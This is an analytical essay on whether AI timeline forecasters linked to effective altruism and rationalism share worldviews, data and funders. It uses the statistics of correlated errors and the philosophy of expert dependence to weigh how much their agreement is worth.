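# Shared worldviews and correlated errors among people who forecast AI

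## What is claimed about AI forecasters, and who they are

AI forecasting means predicting, with dates or probabilities, what artificial intelligence will be able to do and what effects it will have. The forecasts that get the most attention concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach AGI or another stated level. Forecasters often give it as a median, the year by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level.

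Many of the best-known AI timelines come from people linked to effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it supplies much of the money and staff for work on the risks of AI. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a forum about reasoning whose members often state their beliefs as explicit probabilities. The two groups overlap, and neither keeps a membership list, so a person described as linked to them may be paid by one of their organizations or may only read their writing. Critics, including some effective altruists, say that these forecasters share assumptions, friends, funders and data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems and they may make the same mistakes.

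On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from a small group called the AI Futures Project. All six signatories now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone, roughly, as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They tried several methods, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. One was a toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher from outside the group, which yields superintelligence in about a year if AI can drive its own progress through software alone. Nine days later the military news site Defense One ran Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, with a headline that cited experts as saying superintelligent AI may arrive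 "as soon as next year".

The six forecasters, half a dozen methods and an outsider's model amount to more than one piece of evidence, but far fewer than the number of names and methods suggests. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest influence on their change of mind was a single report from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, all six forecasters lose their main reason for changing their minds. Some of their methods would survive, because these extrapolate from self-reported productivity gains or from Anthropic's own chart of how far it has automated its research.

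The number of independent forecasters matters a great deal under Bayesian updating, the rule rationalists favour for revising beliefs. The rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives AGI before 2030 a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) and thinks any given forecaster is three times as likely to publish a short timeline if AGI is that close as if it is not. One short timeline moves the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Three short timelines from independent forecasters move them to 27 to 4, or 87%. If two of the three forecasters copied the other, the reader's estimate should still be 43%.

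### Who produces the forecasts

Seven groups come up again and again in arguments about AI timelines, and they do not all make the same kind of thing.

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write *AI 2027*. That scenario is a detailed story in which coding agents speed up AI research enough to set off an intelligence explosion, where AI improves AI faster and faster. The AI Futures Project has since built a mathematical model that gives a probability distribution for the date of each of several milestones. An early one is the "Automated Coder", which the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

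METR, which Scientific American describes as an independent AI safety group, mostly produces measurements that other people use to forecast dates. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The original AI Futures Model used these measurements to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They therefore added two other ways of setting the threshold, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on AI revenue.

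Epoch AI, a research organisation, collects data on the computing power, cost and test scores of AI models and publishes analyses of the trends. It also looks back at other people's predictions, as in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and enter probabilities or ranges of dates, which the site combines into a community forecast. Each question needs rules for deciding the answer, and these can be peculiar. One long-running AGI question requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a model car. A Metaculus date for "AGI" and an AI Futures Project date for a Superhuman AI Researcher may therefore be close together but refer to different events.

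The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies forecasting by recruiting panels of people to make forecasts, usually both AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. FRI collects probabilities from a known group of people, together with their reasons. It has also begun to collect forecasts from language models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several models estimate the chance of catastrophe.

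AI Impacts surveys machine learning researchers, most of whom do not forecast for a living. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, 53% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave an intelligence explosion at least an even chance. The survey defined this as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

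Sentinel is a small team that tries to anticipate large-scale catastrophes of all kinds, including those involving AI, and publishes a weekly brief. Software filters millions of news items a week, language models pick out the ones that look important, and human forecasters assign probabilities to some of them. Much of this work concerns the coming weeks and months, so only a small part of it is about AI timelines.

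### Four claims inside one complaint

People tend to make the criticism of these forecasters all in one breath. It contains four claims:

1. The forecasters are socially connected.
2. Their beliefs about AI are alike.
3. Their errors are correlated.
4. Readers overrate their agreement.

Each sounds like a small step from the one above it, and none of the steps is automatic.

Records of jobs and grants, like ethnography of the AI safety community, can establish who knows whom, but not what anyone believes. The *AI 2027* team was about as close-knit as forecasters get, since its members spent most of a year on one scenario, but their timelines differed. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028 when the scenario came out, while Astral Codex Ten puts the other members' medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Sharing a model did not settle their forecasts either. In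 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one forecaster explains keeping a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder after two versions of the team's own model gave 2027 and 2028, because the model might be flawed or leave something out.

Forecasters whose median dates are ten years apart can still agree completely on what to ask about, and comparing their medians would miss that. AI Digest, which Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project co-founded, ran a survey asking people to predict AI progress during 2025. About half of the questions were about tests related to AI research and development. The rest covered matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, loss of human control, revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI's reviewer remarks that the survey helps to track "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and then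 to danger. The reviewer thinks this worldview is at least partly right.

Forecasters with similar beliefs will make similar errors partly as a matter of arithmetic. A forecaster's signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, which keeps the direction of the mistake. If two people both forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030, their signed errors will be equal whatever happens, and both will be zero if it arrives that year. Agreement is a concern only when the errors are large and recur, which can happen in two ways. A shared bias is an average error in the same direction for every member of a group, such as a habit of naming dates two years too early. Correlated errors rise and fall together across questions, so averaging the forecasts does not cancel them.

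Errors can be correlated even among people who seem to disagree. Suppose one forecaster says 2028 and another says 2035, but both extrapolate METR's time horizons. If those horizons overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, both dates will tend to be too early for the same reason. The similarity of forecasts is therefore a poor proxy for the correlation of their errors. Measuring the errors requires many questions whose answers are now known, and questions about when AGI will arrive can't be resolved yet. Shorter-range questions about test scores or company revenue can be, but someone who misjudges next year's test scores won't necessarily misjudge the arrival of AGI in the same way.

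The claim that readers overrate forecasters' agreement is separate from the claim that forecasters make correlated errors, since readers who know about the correlation could discount the agreement accordingly. Lifland and colleagues said in the opening paragraphs of their post how much they owed to METR, so an attentive reader could adjust for it, but someone who saw only Croxton's headline, with its unspecified "experts", could not. The headline is still weak evidence of what anybody concluded from it. A better test would show people two matching forecasts, tell half of them that both rest on the same data, and see whether that half changes its mind any less. Readers can also underrate agreement by treating six people as one when the six have really checked each other's work.

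### The case that the evidence explains the agreement

The obvious reply to the critics is that informed people agree because the evidence supports the same conclusion. Astronomers' agreement about the next eclipse is no less credible because they went to the same few universities. On this view, the social ties are largely a consequence of the beliefs. A person who studies AI, concludes that AGI may be near and finds this alarming will look for work among others who agree. Close observers would arrive at similar dates for AGI even if they never spoke to one another, and many of those who still disagree would not have looked closely.

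Recent history gives the reply some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. This is roughly the order one would expect if knowledge of the field drives the forecasts. But the comparison covers only one period of fast progress, when anyone inclined to predict rapid advances would have done well, whether from insight or temperament. Todd is also an insider, having co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism.

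If forecasters agree because of the evidence, capable outsiders who study the same material should move towards the same dates. If they agree because they share a worldview, the gap between them and outsiders should remain even after the two groups exchange arguments. Which explanation is right may well depend on the question. Informed people disagree widely about the chance of disaster, for instance. Forecasting Research Institute compares an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades with its expert panel's figure of 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The events and periods differ, but extinction would presumably count as a catastrophe, so definitions are unlikely to account for much of the gap. It is more plausible that the evidence points to one answer about next year's coding agents than about the fate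 of humanity.

The reply also doesn't solve the counting problem, because forecasters who share good evidence are more likely to be right but are still not independent. Astronomers who predict an eclipse from the same table of orbits will all be wrong if the table has a misprint, even if they have sound judgement and few friends in common. Similarly, an honest and competent forecaster with no link to effective altruism who relied on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace would repeat any error in it.

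### Too early or too late

Todd found that forecasters had expected AI advances later than they came, and Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 made the same error. Critics mostly suspect the opposite bias, which would be unsurprising because the field attracts people who feel urgency, and funders who feel it too pay for their work. The AI Futures Project, which many people associate with short timelines, also predicted dates that were too late. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by then.

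Members of a close community could all forecast dates that are too late. The forecaster who stayed at 2030 when the models gave 2027 and 2028 was being modest about the models, which is usually a virtue. But if most members of a group shift their forecasts later, out of modesty or fear of looking foolish, their errors will share a sign, just as they would if they were all too enthusiastic. The signed error is negative when a forecast date is too early and positive when it is too late. AGI has no agreed arrival date to subtract, so nobody yet knows which sign the errors will have.

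## How shared errors weaken the agreement of a group

Nobody can compute the signed error of an AGI forecast yet, but simple statistics show how much a group's agreement would be worth if its members' errors had more or less in common. Imagine n forecasters who answer many questions, each asking for the date of some event. Every forecaster's signed error on a question is the sum of three parts:

error = b + s + p

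The first part, b, is the group's shared bias, which is the same for every forecaster on every question. The second part, s, is also the same for every forecaster but changes from question to question. For example, data that overstate progress in coding and understate it in robotics would make the whole group's forecasts too early for coding and too late for robotics. The third part, p, is each forecaster's own error, which is independent of everyone else's. Both s and p average to zero over many questions.

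Variance measures how widely errors scatter around their average. Let S be the variance of s and P the variance of p, which for simplicity is the same for everybody. One forecaster's errors then have a variance of V = S + P. The correlation between two forecasters' errors, r, is the fraction of this variance that they share, or S/V. Averaging the n forecasts does nothing to s, because everyone has the same one, but the personal errors partly cancel and leave a variance of only P/n. The variance of the average error is therefore

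S + P/n = rV + (1 − r)V/n = V × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is just V/n. The effective number of forecasters is how many independent ones would give an average with the same variance as the group's. Comparing the two expressions gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Fifty forecasters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 50/(1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 3.2, independent forecasters. Adding more forecasters with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

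| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 50 forecasters | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Recruiting another fifty people whose errors have the same correlation of 0.3 would raise the effective number of independent forecasters only from 3.2 to 3.3. Halving the correlation among the original fifty would raise it to 6.

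The formula does not include the shared bias, because variance and correlation both measure departures from the average error. Suppose that each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of five years, and that everyone is also two years too early on average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so for one forecaster it is 4 + 25 = 29, a typical miss of 5.4 years. Averaging fifty forecasters with independent errors cuts the typical miss to 2.1 years, and adding more forecasters cannot bring it below two. With a correlation of 0.3, the average of fifty typically misses by 3.4 years. A group can therefore have uncorrelated errors, and an effective number equal to its headcount, and still be two years early on average. Anyone who learns the size of a stable bias can subtract it, but this does not work for s, which changes sign from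 one question to the next.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the effective number for information sources of any kind. They used the joint distribution of the sources' errors, focusing on the case where it is normal (bell-shaped), and called the resulting upper limits on precision "remarkably low". They also considered how much the information is worth to someone making a decision. When sources are dependent, the value of each additional one can fall quickly, and even an unlimited number may be worth considerably less than knowing the answer.

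The formula assumes that every pair of forecasters has the same correlation, but real groups have cliques. If fifty forecasters belong to two communities of 25, with a correlation of 0.6 inside each community and none between them, each community counts as 1.6 independent forecasters and the whole group as 3.2. Adding the second community doubles the effective number, even though its members are as correlated with each other as those of the first.

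Members of a group can have different origins and still make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading language models from seven model families as judges of text, on a task with 100 human annotations for each item. Together, the nine models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Because the judges were AI systems, the result can't supply a value of r for people who forecast AI.

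### What a spread of forecasts is worth

The effective number describes how a group does over many questions. On any single question, the following is true whatever the forecasters' errors have in common:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

If one forecast is x, the group's average forecast is c and the true date is t, then the forecaster's error, x − t, equals (x − c) + (c − t). Its square is (x − c)² + 2(x − c)(c − t) + (c − t)². The middle term averages to zero over the group, because the forecasts' differences from their average sum to zero. The group's average squared error therefore equals the variance of the forecasts plus the squared error of the average forecast.

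Suppose three forecasters predict that an event will happen in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and it happens in 2028. Their errors are 2, 12 and 22 years, so their average squared error is 210.7. Subtracting the variance of their forecasts, 66.7, leaves 144, which is the square of the 12-year error in the group's average forecast of 2040.

By this measure the average never does worse than a member picked at random, though it can do far worse than the best member, who in this case missed by only two years. More disagreement does not necessarily make a group more accurate. If the three had named 2038, 2040 and 2042, the variance would have been 2.7 and the average squared error 146.7, but the squared error of the average would still have been 144. Every forecast in both groups was too late, so spreading them more widely around 2040 did not make the average more accurate.

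A narrow spread is no evidence against a large shared error either. Both b and s move all the forecasts by the same amount, so the spread on one question depends only on the personal errors. Six forecasters who agree to within a year may all be right or may all be off by about ten years in the same direction.

Counting votes is riskier than averaging dates. Imagine three people who each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly. All three are right on 40% of the questions, and only one is right on each of the others, with each person being that one equally often. The majority is then right only 40% of the time, less often than any of its members. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* discusses this possibility and notes that the philosophers on both sides had not estimated how much harm dependence does. The possibility matters for claims such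 as "most experts expect AGI by 2030", which count the experts on either side of a date.

### Why people who work separately still agree

Forecasters can agree closely without copying anyone. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models judges who all have access to the same pieces of evidence, or cues, such as medical tests or past share prices. Each judge's opinion is a weighted average of the cues plus some random noise. Five factors determine the correlation between two judges' opinions. It rises if the cues are more correlated with each other, if there are more of them, or if the judges weight them more alike. It falls if the judges put most of their weight on a few cues, or if their judgements are noisier.

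The correlation between cues usually has the most influence on how closely forecasters agree. People who disagree about which evidence matters will still give similar answers if the cues they use rise and fall together. Suppose AI forecasters have two cues, METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, which have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. If one forecaster puts two-thirds of the weight on time horizons and the other puts two-thirds on revenue, their opinions will have a correlation of 0.93 in the absence of noise. If each relied entirely on a different cue, the correlation would still be 0.5.

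Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who estimated the value of unnamed players from four or five statistics. Each of four groups of experts saw a different set of statistics. The model predicted average correlations between the experts in each group of 0.72, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.60, and the actual correlations were 0.66, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.61. The group whose statistics had an average correlation of 0.61 agreed less than the group whose statistics averaged 0.49, so agreement did not depend only on how correlated the statistics were. The model predicted this order correctly because it also used the number of statistics, the weight experts gave each one and the noise in their judgments. The researchers estimated the weights and noise from the experts' answers. The test was small, with about four experts in each group.

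All these are correlations between opinions, but the effective number of forecasters depends on the correlation between their errors. Good forecasters agree partly because their forecasts follow the truth. Suppose the true dates of many events have a standard deviation of ten years, and two forecasters make independent errors with a standard deviation of three years. Their forecasts will have a correlation of 0.92, while their errors have a correlation of zero. Anyone who put 0.92 into the formula would conclude that the pair was worth barely more than one forecaster, when it is worth two. The correlations between experts that Broomell and Budescu collect from earlier research, such as 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, can't be used directly in the formula either.

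But accuracy alone does not seem to explain that much agreement. If two judges' opinions each correlate with the truth at v, and the judges have nothing else in common, their opinions should correlate with each other at v². The baseball experts' estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the players' actual values, which implies a correlation of 0.44 between experts. The correlations in all four groups were well above this, although the 0.66 is an average over all 16 experts and may not fit each group. Broomell and Budescu also find only weak support in their model for the idea that experts agree so closely just because they are accurate.

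The same comparison would be right for AI forecasters, but it requires an estimate of r from scored forecasts on many questions. A reader who has only two forecasts of AGI, and no scores, must decide on other grounds whether the second adds anything to the first.

### When a second believer adds evidence

Philosophers have debated this problem, usually by asking how a novice who can't judge the subject should decide which experts to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but a novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs.

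Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. The second believer multiplies the first believer's ratio by another one:

P(second believes, given that the first does and the claim is true) / P(second believes, given that the first does and the claim is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if the follower agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, provided that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The second believer adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

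The reader in the earlier example gives AGI before 2030 a 20% chance and moves to 43% after hearing one forecaster predict a short timeline. Suppose a second forecaster would agree with the first 90% of the time when AGI is near and 60% of the time when it isn't. The second forecaster's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the reader should move to 53%. If the two forecasters were fully independent, the ratio would be 3 and the reader should move to 69%.

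On Goldman's account, a second believer who has heard the first believer's reasons can still add evidence by looking for objections the first one missed and finding that those objections fail. But the novice needs some reason to think this has happened. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman rejected this default because the same third person or group very often influences people who work in one field, even if those people do not influence each other.

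In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) objects that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese survey of the dispute, explains Coady's objection with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat the forecast may know nothing about weather but be good judges of weather forecasters, so their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable.

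Coady is right that a person can add evidence by deferring completely to somebody else. Suppose a novice thinks a weather forecaster is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time, and starts out 50% confident that the day will be cold. A forecast of cold should raise that confidence to 70%. Then a friend repeats the forecast. The friend knows the forecaster's record and would repeat the forecast only if the record were good, so the novice should move to 90%, even though the friend has not checked the weather. This is consistent with Goldman's algebra, because the friend is more likely to repeat a true forecast than a false one and so is not what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector.

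According to Alves and Posselt, Jennifer Lackey argued in a 2013 reply that whether a deferring expert's agreement adds support depends on how the expert defers. Experts who defer autonomously check that their source is reliable, watch for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already know. Lackey holds that their agreement adds support even if the belief rests completely on a colleague's word, but that someone who repeats the colleague uncritically adds none. In her view, such a person is irrational and so doesn't count as the colleague's equal, which means no separate rule about dependence is needed.

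*Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) describes a case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, and one person, Dawn, judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. The millions think a particular chicken is male, and Dawn thinks it is female. A novice who knows all this should consider the two sexes equally likely. Without Dawn's judgment, the novice should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or a million had judged it by its strut. The strut-watchers may never have met, so their judgments can be dependent without any copying.

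Barnett proposes that a second opinion adds nothing if a novice who knew the first could have been certain in advance that the second would match it. Two opinions are fully independent if learning the first doesn't change the probability of the second, whether one assumes the claim is true or assumes it is false. Two people who are each right five times in six would agree on at least two-thirds of yes-or-no questions even if they were independent, because both are reliable. In Barnett's example, a novice should be 83% confident after hearing one of them and 96% confident after hearing two who agree independently. If two people never make a mistake on the same question, their agreement is stronger evidence still, because whenever they agree they must be right. Their errors are negatively correlated, which makes the effective number of independent opinions greater than two.

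Barnett accepts the intuition behind Lackey's cases but explains it differently. If a student copies a classmate's exam answer after checking that the classmate is good at logic, the copied answer gives new evidence only to a novice who didn't already know that the classmate had passed the check. That evidence comes from the check, so it would be just as good if the student had missed the exam.

The converse of the proposal is false, since agreement can be unpredictable and still worthless. Barnett describes someone who rolls a die before each question and copies a friend's answer unless the die lands on six, in which case they give the opposite answer. Nobody can be sure in advance that the two will agree, but to anyone who knows the friend's answer, the other answer shows only how the die landed. It is therefore better to use Goldman's test and check whether agreement is more likely when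 the claim is true than when it is false.

### Two forecasters who read the same report

Suppose two forecasters who never speak to each other both read METR's report on Anthropic and conclude that AGI will probably arrive before 2030. The four philosophers would ask different questions about the second forecast.

When two forecasters rely on the same METR report, Goldman would ask whether the second would have noticed if the report was misleading. If both just turn its main figure into a date, they are non-discriminating reflectors of METR, who would follow it whether or not it was right, and the second forecast adds no evidence. If the second forecaster compares the report with other evidence and would sometimes reject it, the agreement provides some further evidence.

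For Coady, the second forecaster's agreement could count even without such a comparison, provided that forecaster is a good judge of organizations that test AI. The forecaster's reliance on the report would then be evidence that METR is trustworthy. That evidence loses most of its value if the reader already knows that everyone in the field trusts METR, or if both forecasters trust it because the same friends do.

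Lackey would be inclined to count both. Alves and Posselt illustrate Lackey's view with a very similar case, in which two experts independently read the same new book and come to believe a claim it makes. Their beliefs depend on their own expertise as well as the book, so a novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from either alone.

Barnett's answer depends on how predictable the second forecast was. If any competent reader would draw the same conclusion from the report, the two forecasts count as one. If competent readers often disagree about such reports, the agreement is evidence that both forecasters read this one correctly.

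Barnett's answer seems the best of the four for this case, because it separates the risk of misreading the report from the risk that the report is wrong. Suppose that a report like this is right 90% of the time, that each forecaster who reads it interprets it correctly 80% of the time, and that a novice starts from even odds. One forecaster should make the novice 74% confident, two who agree should make it 85%, and three 89%. More readers can't raise the novice's confidence above 90%, because they can correct each other's misreadings but not the report's mistakes. If each had read a separate report of the same quality, two would have made the novice 89% confident and three 96%. So Lackey is right that the second reader adds something, but how much more a third or fourth can add depends on how reliable the report is.

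Forecasters who share a report usually know other things as well, and averaging their forecasts can waste that knowledge. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision-maker should combine opinions that depend on each other because of shared information. In a simple case, each forecaster gives equal weight to the shared report and to one private piece of evidence, and all the pieces of evidence are equally accurate and have independent errors. Any two forecasters' errors then have a correlation of 0.5, so the average of a thousand forecasts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Half the weight in the average goes to the report, and the other half is split between a thousand private pieces of evidence. If the forecasters published their private evidence, a reader could weight the report and each private piece equally. The reader's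 estimate would then be about as accurate as the average of 500 independent forecasts, since the reader would have 1,001 pieces of evidence and each independent forecaster would have two.

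## Overlap in staff, funders and cities among forecasting groups

Two forecasters can read different reports and still make the same mistake if they learned to think about AI from the same people. Job histories, grant records and fieldwork can reveal this shared background, which a comparison of their forecasts can't. The main forecasting groups publish a good deal about their staff and funding.

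### Fieldwork on the AI safety community

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in First Monday in April 2024, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, AGI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge.

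The study opens with a fictional computer science student who joins a reading group, follows forum debates about the future of humanity, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and ends up building language models at a tech company. Ahmed and colleagues then examine four "core sites" where they think the community forms and sustains itself: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

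They treat forecasting as one way the community develops and passes on its ideas. If they are right, a short timeline informs people but also gives students a reason to change career now instead of after a doctorate, and those who do so go on to read and write more forecasts. That could explain why timelines are so prominent in the community, but it doesn't make the timelines wrong, since a correct warning would recruit people too.

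The study has some gaps as evidence about forecasters. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore parallel communities in depth, such as AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present-day harms, so the study doesn't show whether AI safety is more close-knit than those communities. They looked where the community gathers, so they would miss a machine learning professor who answers an AI Impacts survey but never visits LessWrong. The study also came out before Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. The researchers wanted to learn how the community develops and maintains itself, which did not require scoring anyone's predictions.

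### What the groups' own records show

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the most prominent funder with ties to effective altruism, and it has funded much of the infrastructure for AI forecasting. According to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, it gave Epoch about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, nearly half of it in a single grant in October 2026. Epoch lists every donation of at least $70,000, and about 96% of the money listed came from Coefficient Giving.

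Open Philanthropy is also the main backer of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), with awards totaling at least $17.7 million. The largest, made in February 2025, was $10.08 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy also lists an earlier pair of grants worth $6.3 million, three small awards, and $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts, the last in *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. Metaculus has received at least $11.25 million for its platform, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus*, plus a $100,000 contract for work on forecasting machine learning. Altogether, Open Philanthropy has given these three groups about $77 million.

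The AI Futures Project and METR, whose work has recently done the most to move forecast dates earlier, get their money from sources other than Coefficient Giving. The AI Futures Project depends mainly on one individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. METR lists many donors, but Coefficient Giving is not among them. Many have no particular connection to effective altruism, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and TED's Audacious Project. METR refuses money from AI companies and from employees of the leading ones, although the companies let it use their models for free.

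These two clusters of funding overlap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also given Epoch $646,000 and recommended grants to METR. METR receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both have roots in effective altruism.

| Group | Where founders or staff came from | Main funders | Recorded ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | OpenAI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Center for AI Policy, EA Funds | Survival and Flourishing Fund; one individual donor | Analysed a 2025 survey with AI Digest and Epoch AI |
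| METR | Alignment Research Center, AI companies, Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours | Audacious Project; many foundations and individuals | Engaged Epoch AI to build a software benchmark |
| Epoch AI | A volunteer group that began in 2021 | Coefficient Giving | Worked for METR; analysed the 2025 survey |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Academic forecasting research | Coefficient Giving | Recruited experts for a 2023 study through its funder |
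| Metaculus | Physics and data science | Coefficient Giving | Forecast machine learning under contract to its funder |

METR gives its location as Berkeley, California, and the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* places the AI Futures Project there too. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes its team as global, although Epoch too began close to effective altruism. When Epoch reported on its first year, its only large grant was $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, and its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement.

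People move between these organisations. METR's technical staff includes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential report on AI timelines while at Open Philanthropy, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who used to work at Epoch. Two AI Futures Project researchers, Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead, were fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) looks different because, although it announced its launch on the Effective Altruism Forum, its core team included Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made forecasting tournaments well known, and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

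Among the joint projects, AI Digest's 2025 survey has the most overlapping ties. The AI Futures Project, AI Digest and Epoch analysed the results together. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and co-founded Sage, the organisation behind AI Digest. Open Philanthropy has funded both Sage and Epoch. These ties matter little for checking whether an AI company's revenue passed a certain figure, but they could matter for deciding which questions to ask. A reader who sees three organisations on an analysis might assume that three separate groups of people had thought the choice of questions sensible.

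Some of the people who produce the forecasts also write commentary on them. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*, Scott Alexander lists posts he wrote or co-wrote for the AI Futures Project. One is about METR's finding that AI time horizons double about every seven months, and whether the true pace might be faster. A reader could come across the finding at METR, its interpretation at the AI Futures Project and a recommendation on Astral Codex Ten, and count three sources, when there is only one measurement, interpreted by one circle of people.

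### What money could do to a forecast

A funder may make forecasts more alike just by choosing their subject, without asking for any particular answer. Open Philanthropy justified its 2024 grant to Metaculus partly by saying it could improve forecasts in areas where Open Philanthropy works, such as AI and biosecurity. The funder's priorities therefore help determine which possible events forecasters assign probabilities to.

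A funder can also affect who answers. In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a study funded by Open Philanthropy. The worried participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists. This was a sensible way to find worried people, but they probably had more in common than 11 worried experts from unconnected places would have. In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, the head of Sentinel warns about an extreme version of this, in which somebody picks sympathetic forecasters, asks them leading questions and uses the results "essentially as propaganda".

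Funders have sometimes made forecasts themselves. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, published a one-table summary of the evidence on when transformative AI would arrive. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* found that six of the nine pieces it linked to were Open Philanthropy's own analyses. The review considered the selection a reasonable balance between brevity and coverage, and Karnofsky had disclosed where the pieces came from, but it asked how much weight each one had received. A forecaster who took the table as a survey of the field and then applied to Open Philanthropy for a grant would have been relying mostly on the prospective funder's own analyses.

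Pressure on individual staff is harder to document. After several researchers from one organisation announced a startup, *casebash's Shortform* suggested that forecasting and evaluation groups should be more careful about whom they hire. An employer who took this advice would choose forecasters partly for loyalty to a cause, and people who welcome rapid AI progress would find it harder to get hired. This forum comment is not evidence that any employer did so.

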